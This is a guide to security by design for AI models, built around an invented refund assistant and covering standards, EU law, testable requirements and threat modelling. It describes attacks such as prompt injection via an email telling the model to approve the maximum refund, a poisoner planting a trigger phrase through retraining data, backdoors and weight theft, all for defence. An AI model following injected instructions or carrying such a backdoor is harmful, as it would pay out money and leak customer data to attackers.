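# Security by Design in AI Model Development: Requirements for Designers, Developers and Testers, and Model Validation in Change Control

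## What security by design means for a trained model

Security by design means setting a product's security requirements before building it and keeping evidence that the finished product meets them. Its opposite is adding protection after the product is built, usually once an attacker or researcher has found a weakness. Security by design comes from ordinary software and needs some changes for AI models, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written line by line. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of data. The data, the weights file and each later retraining therefore need security requirements as much as the program code does.

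A joint guide to secure software from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describes the habit of building first and fixing security later. A manufacturer ships a product, someone finds a flaw, and customers install the repair at their own expense. Often the manufacturer corrects only one place where the program accepts dangerous input, and attackers find other paths through the code that lack the correction. A designer who had sent all input through a single checked route from the start would have prevented the whole class of flaw.

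The agencies concede that this approach may raise development costs and that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities, but they expect it to save money on maintenance and patching in the long run. The case for starting early is, if anything, stronger for a trained model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned training data only after training, if at all. By then the bad examples have shaped the weights, and their effect cannot be deleted like a faulty line of code, so the dependable remedy is to clean the data and train again.

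### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "security by design" is older than the government guidance that made it prominent. In August 2022, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was already calling it a key principle of traditional software development. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) advised teams to look for weaknesses while drafting requirements.

The best-known statement followed on 13 April 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023). CISA wrote the guide with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber security authorities of six other countries. Eight more agencies joined for an expanded edition, which CISA announced that October. The guide has three principles. Manufacturers should take ownership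 of their customers' security outcomes, judging themselves by what happens to customers rather than by their own effort. They should be transparent, for example by publishing complete reports of vulnerabilities. Senior executives should lead the work because they decide what gets money and time.

The October edition stated that the principles cover AI models, though some practices might need adapting. NCSC and CISA adapted them a month later in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) dates to 27 November. The guidelines repeat the three principles and arrange their advice under design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Ownership involves more for AI, because a company that uses someone else's model usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risks. NCSC and CISA therefore want the provider of each AI component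 to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Later documents, including the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, build on these guidelines. The guidelines are agreed advice, and a team that follows them still has to show by its own tests that its model is secure.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

The refund assistant is an invented system. A company fine-tunes (further trains) an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, on 40,000 past support tickets and retrains it every month. The assistant reads customer emails and can issue refunds of up to 100 euros, so text written by strangers can influence payments.

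### The pipeline and the attacks that reach it

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data and code into a deployed model: collection, cleaning, training, fine-tuning, evaluation, packaging, deployment and monitoring. Each step produces an artefact, something the team can store and check. An attacker may be able to alter or steal it.

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, is an early map of these attacks. It divides the life cycle into ten stages and shows where each of six main threats, with their sub-threats, could occur. The table below defines seven attacks and gives their place, or nearest equivalent, on that map.

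| Attack | What the attacker does | Place on the 2021 map by ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants data that changes what a model learns | Eight of the ten stages; not testing or evaluation |
| Backdoor | Hides behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Part of poisoning |
| Evasion | Makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong | Monitoring only |
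| Model extraction | Queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to build a copy | Monitoring only, as an "oracle" attack |
| Weight theft | Copies the weights themselves | Model design onwards, as "model disclosure" |
| Malicious model file | Hides program code in a model file, so that it runs when someone loads the file | All ten stages, as a compromised component |
| Prompt injection | Places text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions | Absent |

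For the refund assistant, collection produces a raw dataset of 40,000 tickets and a record of where they came from and what has been done to them. Customers wrote much of this text, so an attacker can poison the dataset by writing to customer support, without breaking into any system. Cleaning produces an edited and labelled dataset, and whoever decides which past refunds count as correct directly influences what the model learns. ENISA lists label tampering as a separate threat. It also identifies data leaks as a threat at every stage, which matters here because support tickets are full of personal details.

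Training produces the base weights, which in this example the company receives as a file from an outside organisation. The file may contain a backdoor or code that runs when the file is loaded, or it may not be the model it is labelled as. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* cites a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to give false output and uploaded it to a public model hub, disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. Fine-tuning then adds a second set of weights, along with the training code and settings. Any poisoned tickets affect the model at this stage, and a compromised software library could interfere with the run.

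Evaluation produces a test report. The 2021 map shows no poisoning at this stage, which seems to understate the risk, because someone who can edit the test emails can get a faulty model approved. Packaging, which has no column on the map, combines the weights file, the configuration and the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every email) into the bundle that will go into service. An attacker with access to the bundle could swap the weights or rewrite the prompt between testing and release.

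Deployment produces a running service that can access the refund system. Anyone can download the base model, but the fine-tuned weights are the company's own, so weight theft is still a threat. NCSC and CISA warn that attackers with access to a model may be able to reconstruct the data it was trained on, in this case the tickets.

Monitoring logs what customers send and what the model does. During live use, attackers can attempt evasion, model extraction and prompt injection through the same interface that customers use. A prompt injection against the refund assistant could be an ordinary complaint with a final line telling the model to approve the maximum refund. NCSC classes prompt injection as a form of evasion, but the two deserve separate tests because an injected instruction can be a plain sentence with no subtle alteration. Attackers may also run up the bill. ENISA already listed inputs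 built to consume computing time, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes the current version, "denial of wallet", in which complex queries or loops drain the budget of an organisation that pays by use. If logged emails are added to the next month's training data, an attacker can also put material into the dataset by emailing the live service.

### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

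CISA argues that AI is software and that standard engineering practice applies to it, including the component inventories used for other software. ENISA took a compatible view in 2021, saying that conventional controls work well for information systems but that machine learning needs additional ones. Three properties of trained models create this need.

A reviewer of a conventional refund program can find the line that rejects payments above 100 euros and check that it is right, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Tech Monitor's report on the NCSC's principles says that the logic of models and the data behind them are often opaque to the security experts who inspect them. Reviewers therefore have to rely partly on provenance, which is limited for many downloadable models. An open licence does not oblige a publisher to release the training data. According to Help Net Security's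 *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA recommends that organisations treat a model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance if they cannot see its training data and training process, and manage its risks more strictly. The refund assistant's base model belongs in that group unless its publisher has disclosed both.

Running the same training code on different data produces a different model. If the company runs the same program on the tickets up to June and again on the tickets up to July, the two resulting models may handle the same email differently, even though a code review would find no change. NCSC concludes that whoever creates and labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. It adds that datasets change so often for good reasons that a team can find it hard to tell a malicious change from a legitimate update. NCSC and CISA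 therefore ask for update procedures that allow for possible changes in behaviour whenever the data, model or prompt changes, and suggest handling major updates as new versions.

Many faults in a model show only in statistical tests. Suppose the assistant grants an unjustified refund on one email in a thousand. If a tester tries *n* emails drawn at random, the chance of seeing no fault is 0.999 to the power *n*. For 100 emails that is about 90%, so the tester would very probably report a clean result. Bringing the chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 emails. Even this calculation overstates what the test can catch, because it assumes random emails and an attacker does not write at random. A backdoor triggered by an odd phrase could go undetected through any number of ordinary messages. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* lists the inability to verify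 a model under all input conditions among the inherent weaknesses of machine learning, and notes that each retrained version needs a new security assessment. That could mean several assessments a day for some applications, and it means one a month for the refund assistant.

### Requirement, control, test and evidence

Distinguishing between requirements, controls, tests and evidence helps keep the work in order, but people often confuse them. A requirement is a statement of what must be true, with an owner and a test that can fail. A control is the measure that makes it true. The test checks whether the control works, and the evidence is the lasting record of the result. In an NCSC example, a team that expects hostile inputs sets a requirement for robustness and meets it with adversarial training, a control in which the model learns from examples of attacks.

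The refund assistant's weights file provides a fuller example. The requirement is that the live service runs only the weights that the validator approved, and a named developer is responsible for meeting it. The control is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The service computes the hash before loading the file and stops if it differs from the approved value. To check this, a tester changes one byte in a copy of the file and tries to start the service with it. If the service starts, it does not meet the requirement. The evidence is the dated log of the attempt, with both hashes and the tester's name.

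If the team had written "use hashes" as its requirement, it could have complied while storing the approved hash in the same folder as the weights, where an intruder could replace both. ETSI requires developers who share model components to release hashes so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. A matching hash shows that the file is the approved one, but not that the approval was sound, so a model poisoned before approval would still pass the check.

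### Four roles

Designers decide what the system is and what it may do; in the example, a designer set the 100-euro ceiling. Developers build the system, and testers try to break it. Validators judge whether the evidence justifies releasing it. These roles are not necessarily job titles, and in a small company one person may fill two of them.

*Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that the people who verify and validate a system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. This separation helps because whoever designed a test is badly placed to notice what it leaves out. A developer who also validates the system is in an even worse position, because they are approving their own work.

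In ETSI's European standard, a "Developer" is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system, whereas here it is a job role. The company behind the refund assistant is a Developer under the standard because it adapts a model by fine-tuning it, even though it never trained the base model. It is also a "System Operator" because it runs the result. When the standard requires Developers to ensure that a security assessment takes place before release, the duty falls on the company, which would normally give the work to its testers rather than its programmers. The standard's provision on training in secure coding, however, uses lowercase "developers" to mean the staff who build the system.

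## Writing requirements that can be tested

A team rarely has to invent its security requirements, because several public bodies have published catalogues of good practice for AI projects and the law imposes some duties. But most catalogue entries are too general to test, so the team has to choose the ones that matter to its system and rewrite them as specific, testable requirements.

### Three catalogues to start from

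The 2021 ENISA report that mapped attacks onto the life cycle also lists 37 controls. Eleven are organisational, such as access rules and asset inventories. Ten are technical measures that would suit almost any software project, and sixteen are specific to machine learning, such as adding examples of attacks to the training data. The list is now mainly of historical interest, but the report's warnings still hold. ENISA wrote that nobody had validated the controls in depth or standardised how to apply them, and that some involve trade-offs. For example, a model whose decisions are easy to explain may also be easier to fool. Enlarging the training set dilutes poisoning meant to make a model perform badly, but does less against a backdoor.

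*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by NIST in July 2024 as SP 800-218A, is a more detailed catalogue. It extends NIST's general framework for secure software, and readers need both documents. Of its 48 tasks, 21 have high priority, 22 medium and five low. Many tasks include recommendations, which an organisation should carry out, and considerations, which it should think about carrying out. The priorities are meant only as a starting point, and some are debatable. Archiving the files behind each release has low priority, yet an auditor can check very little a year later without them. The catalogue also does not cover the deployment and operation of the finished system, which is when the refund assistant handles money.

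ETSI's European standard EN 304 223 covers the whole life of a system in 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "must" may appear only in direct quotations. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

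The choice between "shall" and "should" can surprise a reader. ETSI requires an audit trail that covers prompt management, but elsewhere only recommends logging changes to system prompts. A company whose system prompt influences payments would do well to treat both as requirements.

The catalogues differ most visibly in their requirements for protecting a model's weights. ENISA calls for role-based access rights, with no more access than each role needs. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to the weights, and suggest considering whether to bar people from them altogether. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" wherever the weights could be confidential, which is the firmest wording but the least precise. A sensible approach is therefore to take the list of topics from ETSI and the detail from Booth and colleagues.

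### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is preparing a fourth catalogue, a set of "overlays" that adapt its existing SP 800-53 to AI. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from it and adjusts their wording and settings for one kind of system.

NIST renamed the COSAiS project COSIS on 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so readers will see both names.

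NIST has not yet published the overlay for developers. In early December 2026 the project's page still listed it as a proposed use case, and the only overlay text there was a January outline on predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) numbers the developer overlay IR 8605C and plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developer overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the practices of Booth and colleagues and to NIST's draft advice on preventing misuse. A team that starts from Booth and colleagues now should therefore have little to redo later.

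### What the law requires, and of whom

A private company must follow these catalogues only if a law or contract requires it to. In the European Union, two laws impose security duties directly.

The AI Act places most of its security duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, including written procedures for design, testing and managing modifications.

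These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the postponement law with effect from 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also lets providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, provided the level of protection does not fall. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

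General-purpose models, like the one the refund assistant is built on, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out this duty in more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand, and to adopting measures to match. Signing is voluntary, and the preamble to the July amendment notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The underlying duties are still in force. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that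 the amendment did not defer them.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software more broadly. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes its scope as "products with digital elements" that are made available on the EU market and connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. The duties fall mainly on manufacturers. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the time limit as 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, those duties generally don't apply to products sold before then unless the manufacturer substantially modifies the products, but the reporting duty covers older products, including those the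 manufacturer no longer supports.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 17, for uses in Annex III | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 17, for products in Annex I | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, security of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of those models | 2 August 2025 |
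| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |

Both laws apply to a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements. If the system satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Manufacturers may have little time to use the supporting standards, because the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives 30 October 2027 as the expected date for some of them, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

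Few of these duties seem to apply to the refund assistant. Deciding on refunds is not an Annex III use, and under the July amendment, systems used solely for user assistance or service efficiency do not count as safety components. The company did not train the base model, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 tickets is unlikely to make the company the provider of a general-purpose model. The company runs the assistant for its own customers and does not sell it. More of the duties could apply if it sold the assistant to other shops or distributed it as part of an app. Data protection law applies to the tickets in any case. The company has to set most of the assistant's other requirements itself.

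### A fixed baseline or a selection by risk

A company in this position can adopt a whole catalogue as a fixed baseline, or assess its risks first and adopt only the entries that address them.

The best argument for a fixed baseline is that teams left to choose their own requirements may choose badly. A team with a launch deadline has a reason to find few serious risks. It may also lack the knowledge to find them, and there is little data on how often attackers succeed against systems like its own. A baseline removes the temptation to understate risks and most of the guesswork. It also lets a buyer compare two suppliers against the same list. NIST's planned overlays rely partly on this idea, because they assume that an organisation has already implemented the standard SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems.

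Booth and colleagues take the opposite view and call their catalogue a starting point, "not a checklist". They want organisations to weigh risk, cost, feasibility and applicability before adopting a task. NIST likewise invites users of its overlays to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. ENISA's list shows why this can be wise. It includes differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model, but ENISA warns that this can greatly reduce performance. It also includes federated learning, which trains a model across several servers so that the data never has to move. That would not help a company whose tickets are all in one database. A team that works through every entry also spreads its effort evenly, while the refund assistant's risks are concentrated where emails arrive and refunds are paid.

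Whether a control needs a risk assessment depends largely on how burdensome it is. Access limits, change logs and file checks take little effort and are useful in almost any system, so debating them each time gains little. Controls that reduce performance or take months to build deserve an assessment. The refund company could reasonably adopt every ETSI "shall" that applies to its role, require anyone who wants to leave one out to justify it in writing, and then choose further measures from Booth and colleagues according to risk. If the company wants to claim conformity with the standard, however, it cannot leave out any applicable "shall".

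### Writing one requirement

A complete requirement has eight parts. The example below starts from a gap in the refund assistant's design, which limits each refund to 100 euros but does not limit the total.

1. Name the asset. Here it is the money that the assistant can pay out.
2. Describe the threat in a sentence, drawing on the team's threat model. A customer discovers wording that wins an unjustified refund and repeats it across many orders, staying under 100 euros each time.
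3. Write one sentence with "shall". "The refund service shall hold any refund that would take the day's total above 2,000 euros until a member of staff approves it."
4. Name one person as the owner. In this case it is the designer who set the 100-euro ceiling.
5. Describe the test. A tester connects a copy of the service to a dummy payment account and sends 40 requests for 100 euros at the same moment. The tester repeats this ten times, resetting the total each time.
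6. Set the pass mark before anyone runs the test. The service pays no more than 20 of the 40 requests in every run and holds the rest for staff.
7. Say what evidence to keep: the dated payment log, the version number of the service and the tester's name.
8. Set a review date. The company picks 1 March 2027, because by then its sales may have outgrown the limit.

The requests arrive together to expose a common programming error that a tester would miss by sending them one at a time. If the service checks the total and then records the payment, two requests can both pass the check before either counts towards the total.

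The 2,000 euro daily limit also needs a reason. Suppose the company normally refunds about 1,200 euros a day. The limit then leaves room for a busy day and caps what an attacker can take over a weekend when no one is monitoring refunds at 4,000 euros. But an attacker could deliberately use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting for a member of staff, so the company needs enough people to clear the queue.

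### Two vague provisions, rewritten

ETSI requires AI systems to be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Few people would object to this, but a tester could not show that a system had failed it. The provision does not specify the attacks or define what counts as withstanding them. It also combines three problems that need different tests. For the refund assistant, it becomes three requirements:

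- The assistant shall not issue a refund that company policy forbids because of instructions in an email. Testers who have read the system prompt write 300 emails containing such instructions. The pass mark is no forbidden refunds.
- The service shall pass any email that it cannot process to a member of staff and pay nothing. Testers send 50 emails that are empty, garbled, extremely long or in a language the assistant does not support. All 50 must reach the staff queue.
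- If the model does not answer within 30 seconds, the service shall pass the email to a member of staff and pay nothing. A tester switches the model off while 20 emails are waiting. All 20 must reach the queue.

The number of emails in the first test is part of the requirement, because a pass mark of zero successful injections means little without it. If one injection email in a hundred succeeded, a test of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of showing no successes, by the same calculation as for random emails. A pass is therefore good evidence that the success rate is below about 1% for emails like those in the test. Attackers will try other wording, which is one reason to have the daily limit as well.

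The second provision covers "proportionate protections" for confidential data and weights. For the weights, the company could write: "Only the deployment service and the two developers on the access list shall be able to read the fine-tuned weights." A tester then tries to copy the file from five other accounts, including those of a contractor and a former employee. The system must refuse all five attempts and log each one within five minutes. The tickets need a separate requirement because they contain personal details and different people work with them.

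Somebody still has to decide what is proportionate, and should record the reasoning. Because the base model is public, a thief would gain only the company's fine-tuning and any customer details recoverable from it. Direct access for two named developers may therefore be acceptable, even though Booth and colleagues recommend indirect access only. A company should restrict access more tightly if its unreleased model cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

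### Requirements for the refund assistant

The traceability table below links each of eight requirements for the assistant to a catalogue entry, an owner, a test and its evidence. The requirement from the previous section, that the service runs only approved weights, would be a ninth row. All the requirements are due for review on 1 March 2027.

| No. | Requirement | Owner | Test and pass mark | Evidence | Catalogue entry |
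|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund service shall hold any refund that would take the day's total above 2,000 euros until staff approve it | Designer | 40 simultaneous requests for 100 euros, ten times; the service never pays more than 20 | Payment log | ETSI 5.1.4-3 |
| 2 | The assistant's account shall be able to look up an order and refund it, and do nothing else in the refund system | Designer | Tester tries every other function; the system refuses each one | Log of refusals | ETSI 5.1.2-6 |
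| 3 | The assistant shall not issue a forbidden refund because of instructions in an email | Designer | 300 injection emails; no forbidden refunds | Emails, outputs and model version | ETSI 5.1.2-2 |
| 4 | Only the deployment service and two listed developers shall be able to read the fine-tuned weights | Developer | Five other accounts try; the system refuses and logs all five | Access log | ETSI 5.2.1-4.2 |
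| 5 | Every change to the system prompt shall have a recorded author and a different approver | Developer | Tester submits an unapproved change; the pipeline rejects it | Change log | ETSI 5.2.4-3 |
| 6 | Every training ticket shall have a recorded source and collection date | Developer | Script checks all 40,000 tickets; none lacks either | Script output and dataset hash | Booth and colleagues, PW.3.2 |
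| 7 | Nobody who trains the model shall be able to read the release test emails | Tester | Each developer's account tries to open them; the system refuses every attempt | Access log | Booth and colleagues, PS.1.2 |
| 8 | Every failed test shall be in the issue tracker, with an owner, within one working day | Tester | Validator compares the last three test reports with the tracker; nothing is missing or late | Signed comparison | Booth and colleagues, PW.8.2 |

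If test 4 fails, a reader can use the table to see who has to act and which ETSI provision the company no longer meets. A reader can also start from an ETSI provision and find the evidence for it, or see that there is none. Gaps are often the most useful finding. A catalogue entry with no row needs a written reason, and a test that isn't linked to a requirement may be a waste of time.

Testers own the requirements in the last two rows, so other people run those tests. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar separation earlier in the work, with a qualified person who took no part in the design checking it against the security requirements. Row 5 is stricter than its ETSI source because the company changed "should" to "shall".

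### Bringing requirements into daily work

Software teams tend to neglect requirements that exist only in a policy document, because most teams work from a backlog, a list of tasks in order of priority. Each requirement should therefore appear in the backlog as at least one item, with its test and pass mark copied in. For requirement 4, the items might be "restrict read access to the weights folder" and "log refused attempts". Booth and colleagues recommend recording the problems that reviews and tests find in the same tracking system, where the team openly weighs fixing them against building new features.

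The next step is to automate the tests that a machine can run. Many teams have a build system that checks every code change and blocks any that fail. Booth and colleagues say their practices can fit into such a system, and that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the security work. They also want the tools to produce evidence while running. Requirements 4, 5 and 6 suit this approach well because a script can try the forbidden accounts every night and save the log.

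Requirement 3 is harder to test, because running 300 emails after every small edit may take too long. The team could run 30 of them on each change and all 300 on each monthly release. The 30-email test detects only serious damage. A model that followed one injection in ten would pass it about 4% of the time, and one that followed one in a hundred would pass it 74% of the time.

Automated checks can also fail without anyone noticing. If the nightly script cannot reach the server, it may record that nobody opened the file and report success. A tester should occasionally break the control on purpose, for example by giving a forbidden account access for an hour in a test copy, and confirm that the check reports a failure.

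Finally, the team can add these tests to its "definition of done", the agreed list of conditions for calling work finished. For the refund assistant, the list could also require that the tests for every affected requirement have passed and that their evidence is in the release record. A developer who has restricted access to the weights would then not be finished until they had seen a refused attempt in the log.

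### Waivers that expire

A team will eventually have a good reason to proceed without meeting one of its own requirements. A waiver is written permission to do so for a limited time. Booth and colleagues accept that a risk analysis may justify relaxing or waiving a requirement, as long as the team records the justification. ETSI similarly allows a company to use a poorly documented model or component if it justifies the decision in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls to reduce it and shares the documentation with its users. The refund assistant's base model may require these steps if its publisher has not disclosed the training data.

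Suppose that 1,200 of the 40,000 tickets come from an old support system that did not save collection dates. Requirement 6 fails, and the developer who owns it asks for a waiver. The request includes the requirement, the exact version of the dataset, the reason and an expiry date of 31 January 2027. As a temporary safeguard, the developer proposes that two colleagues each read all 1,200 tickets and remove any that look planted. At a minute per ticket, this would take each of them 20 hours, which is substantial but manageable.

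The best person to approve the request is whoever would have to answer for the loss, which for this company is probably the head of finance. The developer should not approve it, and neither should anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. The approver may need to be told in plain terms that an attacker could have written some of these tickets and that nobody can now check when they arrived.

Expiry dates are easy to forget, so the build system should enforce them. It can read the waiver from a file, let the failed check through until 31 January and block every release after that. The model already serving customers would still keep running under an expired waiver, so the waiver must also specify what happens to that model. The company might return to the previous model, or lower the daily refund limit to 500 euros until a compliant version is ready.

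Renewals also need a limit. The head of finance might renew a waiver once, after which the chief executive would have to approve any further renewal. If a waiver reaches that stage, the requirement is probably wrong or the company does not care enough to meet it, and it is better to settle either problem openly. This process cannot waive legal duties. If the company began selling the assistant as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, it would still have to report a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting, even if an executive had signed a waiver.

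## Design decisions: threats, model choice and permissions

Several of the refund assistant's requirements exist because its designers chose early on to let the model that reads strangers' emails also pay out money. A designer can undo such a choice on paper in an afternoon, but undoing it after launch may take months. Threat modelling is the usual way to find these choices before launch. The team works out who might attack the system, how, and what they would gain, then decides how to treat each threat.

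### A threat model for the refund assistant

Microsoft recommends starting with assets instead of attacks, and asking which actions the system should never take. The refund company's main assets are its money, its customers' personal details and their trust in its replies. The assistant should never pay anyone except the original buyer, refund more than the buyer paid or reveal one customer's order to another.

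The next step is to draw how data moves through the system:

1. A customer's email arrives in the support mailbox.
2. A program adds the system prompt and the customer's order record, and passes everything to the model.
3. The model writes a reply and, if it approves a refund, an instruction with an order number and an amount.
4. The refund service carries out the instruction, and the payment provider moves the money.
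5. The program logs the email and the outcome, and the log joins next month's training data.

The team then marks each point where outside text enters the system. These include the email, with its subject line and attachments, and the order record, which is easier to miss. Customers type their own names and delivery notes, so an attacker could leave an instruction there weeks before writing to support. The team also marks the log, because it carries outside text into training.

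Schneider argues in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that examining each component separately misses attacks in which every component works as designed. Teams often work this way with STRIDE, a long-established checklist of six kinds of threat. For example, someone might send 200 emails over a month, each with a fair refund claim and the same odd phrase. The mailbox accepts them, the model rightly approves them and the log records them. After retraining, the phrase alone may be enough to get a refund. The team can see this attack only by following one piece of text all the way from the mailbox to retraining.

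The list of attackers should include what each can reach and what they can spend.

| Attacker | Access | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | One account and the support address | An evening and a general-purpose AI model | One refund the company does not owe |
| Fraud group | Hundreds of accounts | Several thousand euros and automated emails | Many refunds under 100 euros |
| Impersonator | The support address and a real customer's name | A few hours | That customer's order details |
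| Patient poisoner | The support address | Months of ordinary-looking emails | A phrase that wins refunds after retraining |
| Vandal | The support address | Very little | A high computing bill or a swamped staff queue |

Insiders belong on the full list too, but the controls on them mostly concern access to code and model files.

Finally, the team ranks the harms and chooses a treatment for each. It can remove a threat by changing the design so that the attack no longer has a target, limit the damage, detect the attack in time to respond, or document that it accepts the loss.

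| Rank | Threat | Likelihood and harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email draws out another customer's details | Medium; legal claims and lost trust | Restrict: the program fetches only the sender's own orders, and details appear only after login |
| 2 | An injected email triggers refunds | High; up to 4,000 euros in a weekend | Remove: take away the model's power to pay |
| 3 | Poisoned emails change the next model | Low; may go unnoticed for a month | Detect: compare each new model with the last |
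| 4 | Huge emails run up the computing bill | Medium; a few hundred euros | Restrict: cap the length and number of emails |
| 5 | Someone copies the model by querying it | Low; the base model is public anyway | Accept, with a review date |

Ranking by euros alone would probably be a mistake, because it would put the leaked details near the bottom. Microsoft observes that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

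ETSI requires the team to redo the threat model whenever it adds or changes a setting, and to tell the system's operators about threats it cannot resolve. The operators must then tell users.

### What attackers can do in late 2026

Attackers no longer need much skill, because frontier AI models can find flaws in software, write working exploits for them, and draft and revise hundreds of attack emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites FORGE, a system in which five specialised agents handle vulnerability assessment, exploitation and detection engineering in a fixed sequence. The refund company should therefore expect attackers to probe its login page, mail software and refund service as well as its model. It should also assume that even the dishonest customer can run an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted until it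 works or the budget runs out.

Prompt injection remains a risk even with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful injections against GPT-5.5 in their own test, even without an added defence, but they warn against treating this as immunity. They cite a large public competition from March 2026 in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. An attacker who can automate attempts needs only a small success rate. If each injected email has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success.

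The attacker probably knows the design as well. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the system's task and tools and can roughly predict its plans, because a defence that survives this attacker will survive weaker ones. This assumption is realistic for the refund assistant. NCSC explains that an attacker can develop an attack on a stand-in built from the same public parent model and then transfer it to the real target. Anyone who guesses the assistant's base model can therefore test attacks on their own system without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

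### The designer's main choices

The easiest way to protect a system is often to give the model less to do. NCSC suggests placing explicit if-then rules outside the model to limit its effect on the wider system, while accepting that this may also limit its benefits. In the refund assistant, a language model is useful for understanding a rambling complaint, but it has no advantage over ten lines of ordinary code for checking whether an order is less than 30 days old.

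Unused functions also pose a risk, which ETSI requires developers to manage. Its example is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the refund assistant's base model can read images, an attacker can hide instructions in a photo. Switching off image input prevents this, but staff will then have to check customers' photos of broken goods.

Permissions matter more than any instruction in the system prompt. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems to perform its function, and the team must assess the risk of each permission. Limiting the model's functions is not enough if it can choose whose order to apply them to. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a customer service chatbot in which a user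 might manipulate the model into returning someone else's order. The paper recommends asking for the user's credentials at the point of action, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. Both checks run in ordinary software, so persuasive text has no effect on them.

Outputs can leak information even when the model has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks in which a chatbot's reply contains a link or image address containing private data. Displaying the image sends the data to the attacker. The refund assistant's replies should therefore contain no links or images except those in the company's own templates. ETSI also recommends checking that outputs do not let users reconstruct training data or gain unintended influence over the system. A confidence score in a reply would fail that check, because an attacker could reword an email until the score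 rose.

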